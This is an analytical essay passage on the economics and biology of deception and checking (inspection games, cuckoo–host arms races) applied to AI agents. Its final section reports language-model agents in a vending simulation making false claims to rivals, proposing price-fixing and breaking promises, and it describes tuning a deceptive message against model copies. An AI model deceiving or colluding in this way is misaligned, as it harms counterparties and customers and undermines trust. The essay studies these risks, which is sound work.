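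Political scientists and economists call this the *inspection game*. *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (Tsebelis, 1990) used it to argue that heavier sentences make the police enforce the law less and leave the crime rate unchanged. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) tested this prediction in a laboratory experiment with 196 people. Half could steal 5 points from another participant, and the other half could spend 5 points to inspect a potential thief and earn 10 for catching one. The punishment was 6 points in fifteen rounds and 25 in another fifteen. In theory, the heavier punishment should have cut inspections from 83% to 20% and left theft at 50%. Inspections fell by less than predicted, and theft fell as well.

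Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment works because people are imperfect strategists. Inspectors kept checking more often than they should in theory, and thieves responded to the extra checking. Fifteen rounds may also have been too few for inspectors to learn how much they could cut back on checking, since each saw only the choices of the people they were paired with.

Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, found another way that penalties can affect crime. In their model, citizens and inspectors copy peers who did better. In very large populations, crime and inspection rise and fall endlessly around the equilibrium. In smaller populations, chance eventually eliminates one behaviour, and a high penalty makes crime more likely to be the one that disappears. Penalties barely above the gain from crime also suppress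 it, while intermediate penalties suppress it least. But the citizens only copy each other, so crime can never return once it dies out. An AI agent that can think of a lie nobody else is telling would start the cycle again.

With the numbers above, lying is profitable whenever the penalty is below 10, even if receivers check every claim, because checks miss half the lies. If the receiver collects the penalty, a successful check is worth *L* + *F* to them, and the share of false claims becomes *k*/(*d*(*L* + *F*)). This is 1.4% with a penalty of 40 and 1.1% with a penalty of 80. Forfeited deposits could therefore reduce lying more if they went to the deceived buyer, although buyers would then have a reason to make false accusations.

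### When receivers stop checking

So far the receiver has acted on every claim that wasn't exposed as false, but sometimes it would do better to ignore them all. Suppose the receiver gains *V* from acting on a true claim and nothing from ignoring a claim. Believing unchecked claims is then worthwhile as long as the share of false ones is below *V*/(*V* + *L*). If *V* is 25 and *L* is 100, that limit is 20%.

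Checking can keep communication going only if the lies that survive it stay below this limit. This requires *k*/(*dL*) < *V*/(*V* + *L*), so here a check must cost less than 10. The table compares a low-cost check with one that costs too much, when would-be liars make up 10% or 30% of senders.

| Cost of a check | Would-be liars among senders | False share of claims | What receivers do | Receiver's average gain per claim |
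|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2% | Check 40% of claims | 22.5 |
| 1 | 30% | 2% | Check 40% of claims | 22.5 |
| 12 | 10% | 10% | Believe everything, unchecked | 12.5 |
| 12 | 30% | 30% | Ignore everything | 0 |

With cheap checks, the number of would-be liars makes no difference to the number of lies. If they are 10% of senders, each lies about 18% of the time, and if they are 30%, each lies about 5% of the time. (If they were fewer than 2%, they would all lie and nobody would bother to check.)

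When receivers can't practically check claims, every would-be liar lies. Receivers still believe every claim as long as would-be liars make up less than 20% of senders. Above 20%, they do better to ignore all claims. This switch hurts receivers little, because claims near the threshold were hardly worth acting on, but honest senders lose everything they had gained from being believed.

### Committing to a checking rate

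Receivers do much better if they can commit in advance to a rate of checking. Suppose a receiver announces that it will check slightly more than 40% of claims, and senders know that it will keep its word. Lying now loses money on average, so would-be liars stay silent. The receiver's total loss falls from 2 per claim to about 0.4, all of it spent on checks. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) describes this as leadership, in which the inspector announces a strategy and commits to it.

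Heavier penalties become useful again if the receiver can commit to a checking rate. With a penalty of 80, checking just over 22% of claims is enough to deter lying, and the receiver's cost falls to about 0.22 per claim.

Commitment can also make communication possible when a single check costs more than it would save. In the last row of the table, each check costs 12 and receivers ignore every claim. If they could commit to checking 40% of claims, they would spend an average of 4.8 per claim and get true claims worth 25. Commitment helps because a known checking policy deters lies in every claim, while a single check can only prevent the loss from one.

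A receiver's promise to check claims is hard to keep. Once lying has stopped, every check seems wasteful, so a receiver that can skip checks unnoticed has an incentive to do so. A software receiver might have an advantage if senders could inspect its rule for choosing which claims to check and see that nobody can change it.

Better detection can increase lying if the sender is the one who commits. Min and Ederer (2025) show this in *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection*, where the sender fixes its policy on lying in advance and the receiver detects some lies. With the numbers above, receivers believe undetected claims as long as no more than a fifth are false, so without detection the sender can mix one lie with every four truths. If free detection removes half the lies, the sender can tell two lies for every four truths, and one will still get through. As Min and Ederer found for weak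 detectors, neither side's payoff changes.

### Checks that condemn honest senders

Real checks also make mistakes in the other direction, as birds do when they throw out one of their own eggs instead of a cuckoo's. Suppose a check wrongly flags 5% of true claims, and the receiver rejects whatever it flags. Each false alarm loses the receiver a claim worth 25. A check is now worthwhile only when

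*x* = (*k* + *fV*)/(*dL* + *fV*),

where *f* is the false-alarm rate. With *k* back at 1, the share of false claims rises from 2% to 4.4%. At the old level of 2%, only 17% of flagged claims would actually be false, which is below the 20% limit, so a sensible receiver would ignore the alarm. Lying has to become more common before the alarm is worth heeding. Even then, more than two-thirds of the flagged claims are true. If receivers check 40% of claims, mistaken penalties also cost honest senders 0.8 per claim.

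*Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2018) examined a harsher case, in which the sender knows which of two states is true and always wants the receiver to guess wrong. A free detector raises an alarm on most lies and on some truths. As with cheap talk, fully honest signaling is impossible between such opponents. When one state is much likelier than the other, the receiver guesses that state and ignores both the message and the alarm. The detector influences the receiver only when the state is less certain, and the sender then mixes truth with lies.

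How often that sender tells the truth depends heavily on which errors the detector makes. If a detector flags 90% of lies and 30% of truths, and both kinds of wrong guess are equally bad for the receiver, Pawlick and colleagues' formula implies that 75% of messages are true. A more cautious detector that flags 70% of lies and 10% of truths has the same 60-percentage-point gap between the two rates, but only 25% of messages are true.

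In the numerical examples, receivers did equally well with both kinds of detector. A message that is usually false is as useful as one that is usually true if the receiver knows which kind it is. Receivers did best when the two error rates were equal. The number of true statements is therefore a poor measure of a detector once senders have had time to adapt to it.

Pawlick and colleagues also found that deceivers can gain when their target has a better detector. In their example, a company hides decoy computers among its real ones and disguises each kind as the other. When a tenth of the machines are decoys, an attacker with a poor detector ignores it and attacks every machine. An attacker with a better detector responds to its alarms and attacks less often, which leaves the company better off.

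Wrongly accusing someone also has social consequences, and people seem to take them into account. In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, Köbis, von Schenk and colleagues built a classifier that detected lies better than people did. Without it, participants were reluctant to accuse others of lying. When it was available, a minority asked for its prediction and consistently relied on it to make accusations. A detector that is easy to consult may therefore lead to more false accusations because its users feel less responsible for them.

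### Leaving the checking to others

A claim on a public marketplace may reach many receivers, and one successful check could warn them all. Suppose 100 receivers see the same claim, each would lose 100 by believing a lie, and a liar's total gain and penalty are still 10 and 40. A sender is indifferent between lying and telling the truth when the chance that at least one receiver exposes the lie is 20%. Each receiver therefore has almost a 20% chance of another receiver exposing a lie for them, so checking becomes worthwhile only when about 2.5% of claims are false, up from 2%.

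The fair comparison is with what the receivers could achieve together. The group loses 10,000 from a single lie, so if the receivers split the cost of one check, checking would be worthwhile until the share of false claims fell to 0.02%. Because each waits for the others to check, they tolerate more than a hundred times as many lies.

Lukyanov and Safaryan (2025), in *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification*, model receivers with different private checking costs. Suppose two receivers would each check 90% of the time if they kept their findings to themselves. If they automatically share findings, each checks only 47% of the time, and a receiver's chance of learning the truth falls from 90% to 72%. If each would check 50% of the time without sharing, sharing raises that chance from 50% to 56%. Both receivers are better off sharing either way, because they save more on checking than they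 lose through mistakes.

Lowering the cost of checking can make everyone worse off in this model. The sender can't lie but chooses how much to reveal, and revealing more costs it more. In one case that fits Lukyanov and Safaryan's conditions, a product has a 20% chance of being good. The sender first publishes a test that proves 60% of products bad and leaves the rest with even odds of being good. Some receivers also check for themselves, and 84% end up knowing the truth. When the average cost of a check falls from 0.42 to 0.25 times the cost of a wrong decision, the sender stops publishing the test. The share of receivers who check then rises from 24% to 40%, but the share who know the truth falls from 84% to 40%, because only those who check now learn it.

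### What a check consists of

The number *k* stands for several costs. The most obvious is the cost of testing a claim, which varies widely between claims. In *Verification Required*, Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026) had language models play senders who described job applicants, insurance claims and used cars. The receivers, also language models, could check half of the attributes within a limited budget, and lost points both for spending on checks and for misjudging the attributes.

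Mahmud and colleagues reran one pairing, with xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast as the sender and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini as the receiver, under different rules. When the receiver could check nothing and claims were free, the sender invented and exaggerated much more. When the receiver automatically saw the truth about every attribute the sender mentioned, the sender largely stopped inventing but left out unfavourable attributes. Checking what a sender states does not expose what it leaves out, unless receivers treat an omission as a sign that the attribute is unfavourable.

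The receivers were not good at deciding how much to check. In the smaller version of the game, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini both scored 0.83 for judging the attributes accurately. But GPT-4.1-mini spent 1.03 on checks while GPT-5-mini spent 0.28, so their final results were −0.20 and 0.56. Mahmud and colleagues also told Grok how often the tournament's best receivers had checked and capped its budget to match. In the larger version, this cut its checking costs by 19% without making its judgments worse. These are older models, and newer ones may budget better, but the checking game assumes that receivers already know when a check is worth its cost.

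Receivers can also check less by investigating only uninformative messages. *A Game-Theoretic Foundation of Deception* (Zhang and Zhu, 2018) models lies that reduce the sender's payoff more the further they depart from the truth. Over part of the range, each true state leads to a different report, so the receiver can work out the truth even from an inflated report. The receiver needs to investigate only when many states lead to the same report.

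Technology can make some claims almost effortless to check. *PCM* (2026) describes a protocol in which an AI agent attaches signed logs of its actions to its message. The receiver checks these offline and marks each claim as proven, unproven or failed. This works for claims such as "I ran the test", but helps less with a claim that a product will suit the buyer, because no log of the agent's actions can settle that.

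Identifying the sender is a separate cost. *PCM* points out that existing security standards can prove who sent a message, but the sender is the party whose claims are in doubt. Identity still matters because it lets receivers remember individual senders, as chickens do, and lets a penalty be applied to the right one. If an exposed liar can return under a new name at a cost of 5, its real penalty is 5, however large the official one. In the first example, that is too little to deter lying even if receivers check everything. Memory also helps only while the sender stays the same. In this respect, an AI seller is more like a stag than a chicken if its operator can replace the underlying model overnight.

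Finally, a receiver can wait for the outcome. The buyer of a useless data-collection program will soon discover the problem without paying for a separate check. By then the buyer has already borne the loss, and the seller may have left. But if the seller can still be found, raising a penalty based on buyers' complaints can reduce lying, because the penalty doesn't depend on anyone's decision to check. Waiting works poorly when results take years to appear, or when a bad result could have many causes besides a lie.

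## Why do some deception arms races escalate and others settle?

In the checking game, liars and checkers never get better at what they do. Among animals, both can improve over generations, which leads to an arms race. Some of these races have produced forgeries that people can hardly tell from the original. Others have stalled, with victims that tolerate being deceived. Much of the difference depends on what each side stands to lose and how often the two meet.

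### Mimics, models and receivers

Mimicry involves a mimic, a model that it resembles and a receiver that confuses the two. In *Batesian mimicry*, a harmless animal resembles a dangerous or foul-tasting one, and predators avoid both. In *aggressive mimicry*, a predator imitates a signal that attracts its prey, as predatory fireflies do with a mating flash. In *brood parasitism*, a bird such as a cuckoo lays its eggs in the nest of another species, the host, which raises the chicks.

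| Kind of mimicry | Mimic | Model | Receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batesian | Kingsnake escapes attack | Coral snake suffers more attacks if predators stop heeding its colours | Predator misses a safe meal |
| Aggressive | Predatory firefly gets a meal | Female firefly loses a mate | Male firefly loses his life |
| Brood parasitism | Cuckoo gets its chick raised | Host's own chicks often die | Host parent loses its brood |

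Batesian mimicry becomes less useful as it spreads. Suppose a predator gains 1 by eating a harmless mimic and loses 9 by attacking a venomous snake. It does best to avoid every snake with the warning pattern as long as fewer than 90% of them are harmless. If the species being mimicked is merely unpleasant and the predator loses only 1 by attacking it, the limit is 50%. More mimics also make occasional probing more rewarding. The number of mimics can therefore settle even if predators never get better at distinguishing them from the species they copy.

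*The evolution of conspecific acceptance threshold models* (Scharf, Suarez and colleagues, 2020) describes field evidence from venomous coral snakes and the scarlet kingsnakes that resemble them. Predators tended to leave even mediocre imitations alone where coral snakes were common, but attacked them more where coral snakes were rare.

A coral snake can't easily escape its mimics by changing colour, because predators avoid the pattern they already know. A host bird, by contrast, has to recognize only its own eggs, so it benefits if they look different from any other bird's.

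### Unequal stakes

In *Arms races between and within species* (1979), Dawkins and Krebs proposed the *life–dinner principle* as one reason a side might get ahead. A rabbit that loses a race with a fox loses its life, but a fox that loses only misses a meal, so selection should be stronger on rabbits. Dawkins later described an opposing effect, the *rare-enemy principle*. If foxes are rare, most rabbits seldom meet one, so slow rabbits do nearly as well as fast ones, while every fox still has to catch rabbits.

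McLean, Herberstein and Kokko (2024), in *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*, combined the two principles in one model. Each predator makes *a* attacks per unit of time, and a proportion *p* of them succeed. Its risk of starving is *b*/(*ap*), so *b* measures how badly it needs each meal. There are *N_x* prey and *N_y* predators, which die of other causes at rates *μ_x* and *μ_y*. Selection is stronger on the prey only if

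*b* < (*ap*)² × (*N_y*/*N_x*) × (*μ_y*/*μ_x*).

For example, suppose predators make ten attacks per unit of time and succeed in half of them, and *b* and both death rates are 1. With ten prey for each predator, a prey animal that cut its attackers' success rate by one percentage point would live about 0.67% longer, and a predator that raised its own by one point would live 0.33% longer. With 100 prey for each predator, the prey's gain falls to about 0.1%, while the predator's stays at 0.33%. The two gains are equal at 25 prey for each predator. Cuckoos benefit from the same imbalance, because every cuckoo has to fool a host but many hosts never meet a cuckoo.

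McLean and colleagues also simulated an arms race in which the faster animal wins each chase. When one species is much faster, being slightly quicker rarely changes the result for either side, so selection for speed weakens on both. The predators' success rate often levels off while both species keep getting faster. Someone who measured only how often attacks succeed would think the race had ended, and could make the same mistake about deception.

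Speed has no downside in this model, so the animals never stop getting faster. Dawkins and Krebs considered several possible outcomes of real races. One side may drive the other extinct, or reach an optimum that keeps the other from reaching its own. Both may reach a local optimum, as flowers and bees seem to have done. A race may also cycle without settling.

Mimicry differs from a chase because the model has something at stake too. Sheehan and Reeve (2020), in *Evolutionarily stable investments in recognition systems explain patterns of discrimination failure*, let all three parties spend effort. The model and receiver try to make recognition accurate, and the mimic tries to prevent it. The chance of correct recognition is roughly the share of the total effort that comes from the model and receiver. If correct recognition is worth *D* to the model and a mistake is worth *M* to the mimic,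 this chance settles at

*D*/(*D* + *M*).

The receiver's stake drops out of the formula because a receiver with more to lose tries harder, and the model then makes correspondingly less effort. These two changes cancel out exactly only because Sheehan and Reeve assume that each extra unit of effort lowers the model's payoff by the same amount. The result also fails if the model has too little at stake to make any effort.

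Suppose *D* is 4. If *M* is 1, receivers are right 80% of the time, and the model and receiver put a combined effort of 0.64 into recognition. If *M* rises to 4, their effort rises to 1 and receivers are right half the time. If *M* rises to 12, their effort falls to 0.75 and receivers are right 25% of the time. The defenders' effort is greatest when the mimic and model have equal amounts at stake, and it falls as the mimic's stake rises further. This may partly explain why some hosts tolerate cuckoos, since a cuckoo chick dies if it is rejected.

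### How strict should a receiver be?

A host can't safely reject every egg that looks unusual, because some unusual eggs are its own. In Kern Reeve's 1989 *acceptance threshold* model of this trade-off, the host compares each egg with a template of its own eggs and rejects any that differs by more than a certain amount. Ruiz-Raya and Soler (2020), in *Signal detection and optimal acceptance thresholds in avian brood parasite–host systems*, explain that a strict threshold makes the host throw out more of its own eggs, while a permissive one makes it raise more parasites.

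Suppose a host bird loses four chicks if it accepts a cuckoo egg and one if it throws out an egg of its own. It should then reject any egg that has more than a 20% chance of being a cuckoo's. Suppose also that half of all cuckoo eggs look odd to the host, and that 5% of nests without a cuckoo egg contain an odd-looking egg. If cuckoos lay in 20% of nests, an odd egg has a 71% chance of being a cuckoo's, and the host should reject it. If they lay in 2% of nests, the chance is 17%, and the host does better to keep the egg, even though it can tell the eggs apart equally well in both cases.

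Birds seem to adjust their thresholds for rejecting eggs. In *Host learning selects for the coevolution of greater egg mimicry*, Xu, Servedio and colleagues (2023) put artificial eggs that resembled either a parasitic cowbird's or the robins' own in the nests of American robins. A day later, they added a deep blue egg to each nest. Robins rejected 18 of 23 blue eggs after seeing a cowbird-like egg, but only 9 of 20 after seeing a robin-like one. *Cuckoo Hosts Fine‐Tune Their Egg Rejection After Experiencing a Parasitism Event* reports a similar change in grey bushchats.

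Scharf and colleagues found 45 papers that derived hypotheses from Reeve's work. About 80% of them confirmed the predictions and 9% contradicted them. This is good support, though more than three-quarters of the papers used the same version of the model, and Reeve co-wrote the review. In one of the exceptions, paper wasps living with a parasitic species made more mistakes of both kinds. The parasite may have interfered with the wasps' ability to recognize intruders, which Reeve's model doesn't allow for.

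### From the first foreign egg to egg signatures

The arms race between cuckoos and their hosts usually starts when a parasite begins laying in the nests of a species with no defences. Some North American birds are still at this stage with cowbirds, because they met them too recently to have evolved to recognize foreign eggs. But parasitic chicks often kill the host's chicks or push them out of the nest, so hosts that reject foreign eggs leave more offspring and rejection spreads.

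When hosts reject a brood parasite's least convincing eggs, its mimicry improves. The common cuckoo has separate lineages that specialize on different hosts. Xu and colleagues report that hosts of the lineages with the best mimicry reject 60–100% of foreign eggs, while hosts of poorer mimics reject at most 40%.

Once a parasite's eggs look like its host's, the host can either become better at telling them apart or lay more distinctive eggs. *How to evade a coevolving brood parasite* (Spottiswoode and Stevens, 2011) compared three warbler species in Zambia. Tawny-flanked prinias had the most varied eggs between females but were the least discriminating. Red-faced cisticolas had the least varied eggs and were the most discriminating, and rattling cisticolas were in between on both measures. In simulations, the two defences benefited hosts about equally. When one defence works well, there is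 probably little pressure to improve the other.

An egg that identifies the female who laid it works as a *signature*. Signatures are harder to forge when their features occur in unpredictable combinations. Suppose a species' eggs come in three colours and three spot sizes. A forgery chosen at random from the existing types would match a given nest one time in three if each colour always came with the same spot size, but only one time in nine if colour and spot size varied independently.

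Caves, Dixit and colleagues (2021), in *Hosts elevate either within-clutch consistency or between-clutch distinctiveness of egg phenotypes*, looked for unpredictable combinations of egg traits in African warblers and weavers. A foreign egg should also be easier to spot when a female's own eggs look alike. But among parasitised species, those with less predictable combinations tended to have less uniform clutches, so these two defences also seem to be alternatives.

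Learning can speed up the race or reverse it. In simulations by Xu and colleagues, hosts that had rejected an egg became stricter with their next clutch. Moderate learning led to stricter thresholds and, unless parasites were very common, to better mimicry. With very strong learning, hosts threw out so many of their own eggs that selection began to favour permissive thresholds again.

### African cuckoos and fork-tailed drongos

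Fork-tailed drongos show how well signatures can work against an excellent forger. Their eggs range from white to reddish-brown and may be plain, speckled or blotched, but each female lays one type all her life. African cuckoo eggs vary over the same range. *When perfection isn't enough* (Lund, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) reports cuckoo eggs in 17.3% of the drongo nests studied in southern Zambia.

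They first measured how closely the cuckoo eggs matched drongo eggs. According to a model of bird vision, a drongo could not distinguish the colour of the average cuckoo egg from that of the average drongo egg. The only significant difference in pattern was that markings covered more of the cuckoo eggs. A statistical classifier correctly identified 65.0% of cuckoo eggs and 67.1% of drongo eggs, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. A similar classifier identified 87.2% of the eggs of the cuckoo finch, whose mimicry of prinia eggs is less accurate.

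Lund and colleagues then ran 114 experiments in which they replaced one egg in a drongo's nest with an egg from another drongo. Cuckoo and drongo eggs are so similar that another drongo's egg could stand in for a cuckoo's. The researchers chose close matches where possible, to make the decision difficult. Drongos rejected 76 of the foreign eggs and accepted 38. In six experiments, they threw out one of their own eggs, and in four of those they kept the foreign one. The overall difference in pattern across five measurements predicted rejection best. No single feature predicted it as well, so drongos probably use whichever features differ.

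From these results, Lund and colleagues predicted how often drongos would reject real cuckoo eggs. They paired a random cuckoo egg with a random drongo egg 1,000 times, and calculated that drongos would reject 93.7% of the cuckoo eggs. When they assumed instead that every drongo laid the average drongo egg and every cuckoo laid the average cuckoo egg, the predicted rate fell to 35.9%. The two species' average eggs were the same in both calculations, so most of the drongos' success comes from the variety of their eggs.

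The 93.7% is a rough estimate, because it relies on only 28 cuckoo eggs and the difference in pattern explained only about 30% of the variation in the drongos' decisions. But the gap between the two rejection rates is so large that the main conclusion is probably right. If a female cuckoo lays 20 eggs a year, only about one would escape rejection. After other nest losses, she would raise about one chick every four years. The species is still fairly common, perhaps because the birds live long or because drongos elsewhere are easier to fool.

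Cuckoo eggs match drongo eggs very well in general, but each cuckoo egg has to match the eggs of one particular drongo. Varied and unpredictable identity marks can therefore defeat mimicry that is almost perfect on average. These marks wouldn't stop a cuckoo that could look at a clutch and then colour its egg to match.

### Why some hosts accept cuckoos

Many hosts accept parasites even though rejection can work this well. Some have not had time to evolve a defence, and for others acceptance may be the best policy. *How Do Oriental Reed Warblers Recognize Cuckoo Eggs?* reports that these warblers accepted every closely matching foreign egg, even before they had laid any of their own. Its explanation is that an unsure bird may lose more by wrongly rejecting its own egg than by accepting a parasite's.

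A host that accepts a foreign egg may not have been fooled. Ruiz-Raya and Soler describe birds that peck only the foreign egg but then keep it. They also describe great spotted cuckoos destroying the clutches of magpies that reject cuckoo eggs, after which the magpies accept more. This extortion works even on a host that recognizes the egg.

Hosts often reject cuckoo eggs that closely resemble their own, yet feed cuckoo chicks that look nothing like their own. In 1993, Arnon Lotem argued that learning to recognize chicks can harm a host. A host whose first nest contains a cuckoo egg usually sees its own eggs as well, so it can learn what they look like. But the cuckoo chick pushes the other eggs and chicks out of the nest, so a host that learned from this first brood would take the cuckoo for its own kind and reject its real chicks in every later brood.

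Suppose a host raises five broods of four chicks, and each brood has a 20% chance of being lost to a cuckoo. A host that accepts every chick raises 16 of its own on average. A host that learns what its chicks look like from its first brood averages about 13.4, because it has a 20% chance of learning to recognize the cuckoo instead and rejecting all its own chicks afterward. Learning can save effort by letting the host abandon cuckoo chicks in later years, but by then the cuckoo has already killed that year's brood. Learning is therefore worthwhile only if the saved effort is worth more than 2.6 chicks.

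Grim (2011), in *Ejecting chick cheats*, doubts that this explains much. Lotem's argument assumes that birds have to learn what to reject, yet in many species first-time breeders already reject foreign eggs. Some hosts also reject chicks. Researchers have filmed gerygones, small Australian songbirds, throwing live cuckoo chicks out of the nest. Gerygones accept the cuckoo's eggs, which fits the rare-enemy principle. Good detection at one stage can leave the next stage undefended, because hosts that reject eggs rarely meet a cuckoo chick and so are under little selection to recognize one.

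### When each side anticipates the other

An agent that can predict the other side's reasoning can find a new trick without generations of trial and error. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) simulates such agents as a buyer and a seller. The buyer first fetches either an apple or an orange, losing reward equal to the distance it travels. The seller sees the choice and sets prices for a second sale. The fruits' values to the buyer add up to 10, and so do their distances and their prices. The seller knows the distances but not the values. All the agents maximize their own reward and differ only in their *theory of mind*, meaning how they reason about the other agent's thinking.

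Suppose the orange is nine steps away and worth 10 to the buyer, while the apple is one step away and worth nothing. A naive buyer fetches the orange for a net gain of 1. A trusting seller infers that oranges are worth at least 9 to this buyer and charges almost that much. A buyer that foresees this can take the apple instead. It loses 1 instead of gaining 1, so the trick is worthwhile if it lowers the price of the orange by more than 2. In the simulations, a buyer with this foresight always took a fruit that was very close, even if it preferred the other one.

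A seller that expects the buyer to bluff learns nothing when the buyer takes a very close fruit, so it prices both fruits the same. It still learns something when the buyer takes the more distant fruit, because a bluffing buyer would have avoided the long walk. A buyer that anticipated this skepticism could manage only small deceptions, mainly when the fruits were about equally far away. The race therefore nearly stopped after one round of bluffing and skepticism.

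Disbelief protects the seller, but it also means that a buyer that really likes the nearby apple can no longer show it. Skepticism can also cost the seller money if the buyer is naive. When the apple is seven steps away, a naive buyer takes it if it is worth more than 7, while a deceptive buyer waits until it is worth about 7.5. If a naive buyer values the apple at 7.2 and takes it, a trusting seller might charge 6.9 for the next apple and sell it. A skeptical seller might charge 7.4, which leaves the orange at 2.6. The buyer would then choose the orange, and the seller would earn 2.6 instead of 6.9. Alon and colleagues mention a related study of repeated games in which such misplaced suspicion led agents to stop trusting each other, leaving both worse off.

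The agents calculated their strategies rather than learning them through play. Each assumed that the other reasoned exactly one step less deeply than itself, which real agents could easily get wrong. The calculations become much harder with each added step of reasoning, so practical limits might end such a race even sooner.

### How far the analogy extends to AI agents

Some of these results should apply to AI agents with little change. A fraudulent agent makes money only if it is believed, while an ordinary receiver may meet one fraudulent message in thousands. The fraudulent agent therefore has more reason to improve than the receiver, as the rare-enemy principle predicts. Receivers also face Reeve's trade-off, since a filter strict enough to stop every fraudulent message would also block honest ones.

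A major difference between drongos and AI agents is that many AI agents are copies of one another. If each drongo has a 6.3% chance of accepting a cuckoo's egg, a cuckoo that tried 1,000 nests would succeed in about 63, and success in one nest would not help it in the next. But a thousand agents running on the same language model are likely to be fooled by the same message. A deceiver could practise on its own copy of the model until it found a message that worked, then send it to all thousand agents. If each attempt had a 6.3% chance of working, finding that message would take about 16 attempts on average.

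In practice, agents have different instructions and information, so the message would probably not fool every copy. But copies can share habits that a deceiver could exploit, such as the AI buyers' tendency to choose the first program listed. Using different language models as receivers, or giving each agent its own secret test, might restore some of the variety that protects drongos.

Copies can also help the defence. Once a developer knows about a trick, it may be able to protect every copy within hours, while birds need generations to evolve a new defence. Deceivers can adapt just as fast, and their task may be easier because they need only one message that works, while the developer has to stop that message without blocking honest ones. Still, in McLean and colleagues' simulations, the species with shorter generations was not always ahead. Rapid adaptation also means that a measured detection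 rate could be out of date within days.

The deceiver and the detector may also be the same system. A language model that gets better at predicting what readers will believe could become better at both writing and recognizing deceptive messages, whereas a mutation that makes a cuckoo's eggs look more like a drongo's doesn't help drongos detect them. Dawkins and Krebs noted a similar complication in ants, where queens and workers are in conflict but share a gene pool. Developers' ability to train language models not to deceive favours honesty, and drongos have no such influence over cuckoos.

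AI agents can also prove their identity much better than birds can. To make a *digital signature*, an agent combines its message with a secret key to compute a number. Anyone with the matching public key can check the number, but nobody can practically produce it without the secret key. Drongo eggs work as signatures only because cuckoos can't change their own eggs to match. A digital signature is secure even if everyone can see it, because it is valid for only one message.

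Thieves can steal keys, however, and receivers have to find out which key belongs to whom. Some software accepts the first key a stranger presents and requires the same key afterwards. If an impostor gets there first, the software will accept the impostor's key and reject the real sender's, much like Lotem's host after its first brood.

Signing keys also don't prevent the equivalent of Batesian mimicry. A kingsnake only has to look like coral snakes in general, and a dishonest seller can sign a false description with its own key, without impersonating another seller.

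## How often do language-model agents deceive their competitors?

How strongly a receiver should defend itself depends on how often other agents try to mislead it. Competition can make agents more deceptive, as it did when El and Zou trained language models to win sales and when Ying and colleagues had bidding agents rewrite their own instructions. But agents that run on language models as released, without such training or rewriting, also make false statements to rivals. In one large study, about one email in twelve contained a false factual claim, though it is much harder to tell how many of those claims were lies.

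### A simulated year of running vending machines

*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,583 emails from Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation maintained by the company Andon Labs. In each of 20 simulated years, competing agents, usually four, ran vending machines at the same location. Thirteen language models took part. Each agent started with $500, paid a fee of $2 a day and went out of business if it failed to pay for ten days in a row. Agents set prices, bought stock from suppliers and could see their rivals' prices and stock. They could also email rivals privately and send them money or products. Their instructions were to run the business profitably, and Li and colleagues found no mention of deception or collusion in archived copies of those instructions.

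The agents' interests conflicted only in part. They competed for the same customers, but they could also pool orders to reach a supplier's minimum and get stock from each other when they ran short. Each agent therefore had some reason to want its rivals to believe its emails.

Li and colleagues classified the emails in three steps. First, Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 sorted each email into one of 12 categories, with the names of the models hidden. Researchers call a language model used in this way a *judge*. Next, the judge listed the email's factual claims, such as a payment made or a price charged, and ordinary software compared them with the simulator's records. An email with a materially false claim counted as misaligned, even if it had seemed harmless at first. Finally, the judge read a summary of the sender's reasoning from just before the email and looked for an explicit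 intention behind it.

By this method, 325 emails (12.6%) were misaligned. They appeared in all 20 simulated years, and 59 of the 79 businesses sent at least one. But "misaligned" is broader than "deceptive", since it also covers threats, manipulative pressure and attempts to fix prices. For example, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 suggested to a rival that they both charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. That would have harmed customers, but it didn't mislead the rival. Collusion of this kind made up about 21% of the misaligned emails. False factual claims made up 65% of them (211 emails, or 8.2% of all emails).

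### Lies or mistakes?

A false claim is deceptive in the functional sense only if it misleads the receiver and benefits the sender. Li and colleagues classified emails by their content, regardless of their effects, so their 8.2% is a rate of false statements and could include many honest mistakes.

The judge found no clear intention to mislead in any of the 131 emails with false claims that had reasoning summaries, which suggests that the claims were mistakes. By contrast, it confirmed intent in 33 of the 87 other misaligned emails that it could examine, mostly proposals to collude. However, a summary can leave out part of a model's reasoning, and the reasoning itself may not reflect what produced the email. The judge also found 69 emails that had passed as harmless even though the sender's reasoning showed that it was knowingly misrepresenting something, so the 8.2% excludes some deception.

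The subjects of the false claims also suggest error. Most were about past actions, with 137 about payments and 70 about transfers of products. An agent could look up any payment in its bank records, and in 73% of the false payment claims the sender had checked those records within the previous simulated day. The recipient could presumably check just as easily. A strategic liar should prefer claims that are hard to check, yet the most common falsehoods were about payments. This argument isn't conclusive, because the software was also better at detecting false claims about payments than about transfers. No tool listed past transfers, so agents had to rely on their memory and notes.

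Agents rarely checked their facts before writing. They sent 755 emails with at least one claim that they could check with a tool, but only 20.5% of these emails came immediately after they had checked any such claim. Checking didn't seem to make claims much more accurate. Claims made right after a relevant check were false 44.1% of the time, compared with 29.1% for the rest, though the difference was no longer statistically significant after Li and colleagues adjusted for claim type and model. Agents may have checked mainly when their affairs were already in disorder.

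Li and colleagues argue against one version of the confusion explanation, that the agents couldn't carry out what they wrote. Agents kept 56.9% of the promises to send money or goods that they made in misaligned emails, compared with 31.5% of those in neutral emails. This is good evidence that the senders could act on their plans, but weak evidence about whether a false statement about last week's payment was a lie.

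The figure for neutral emails is also worrying, because it means that about 320 promised transfers never happened within the time allowed, more than the number of emails with false claims. Some were presumably offers that the other agent turned down. But a promise the sender never meant to keep is deceptive, and checking emails against past records can't detect it.

A mistaken claim about a payment can harm the receiver as much as a lie. A penalty can deter a liar, but a confused agent needs better records or a rule that it must check before making a claim. Li and colleagues suggest such a rule but have not tested it.

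### How reliable are language-model judges?

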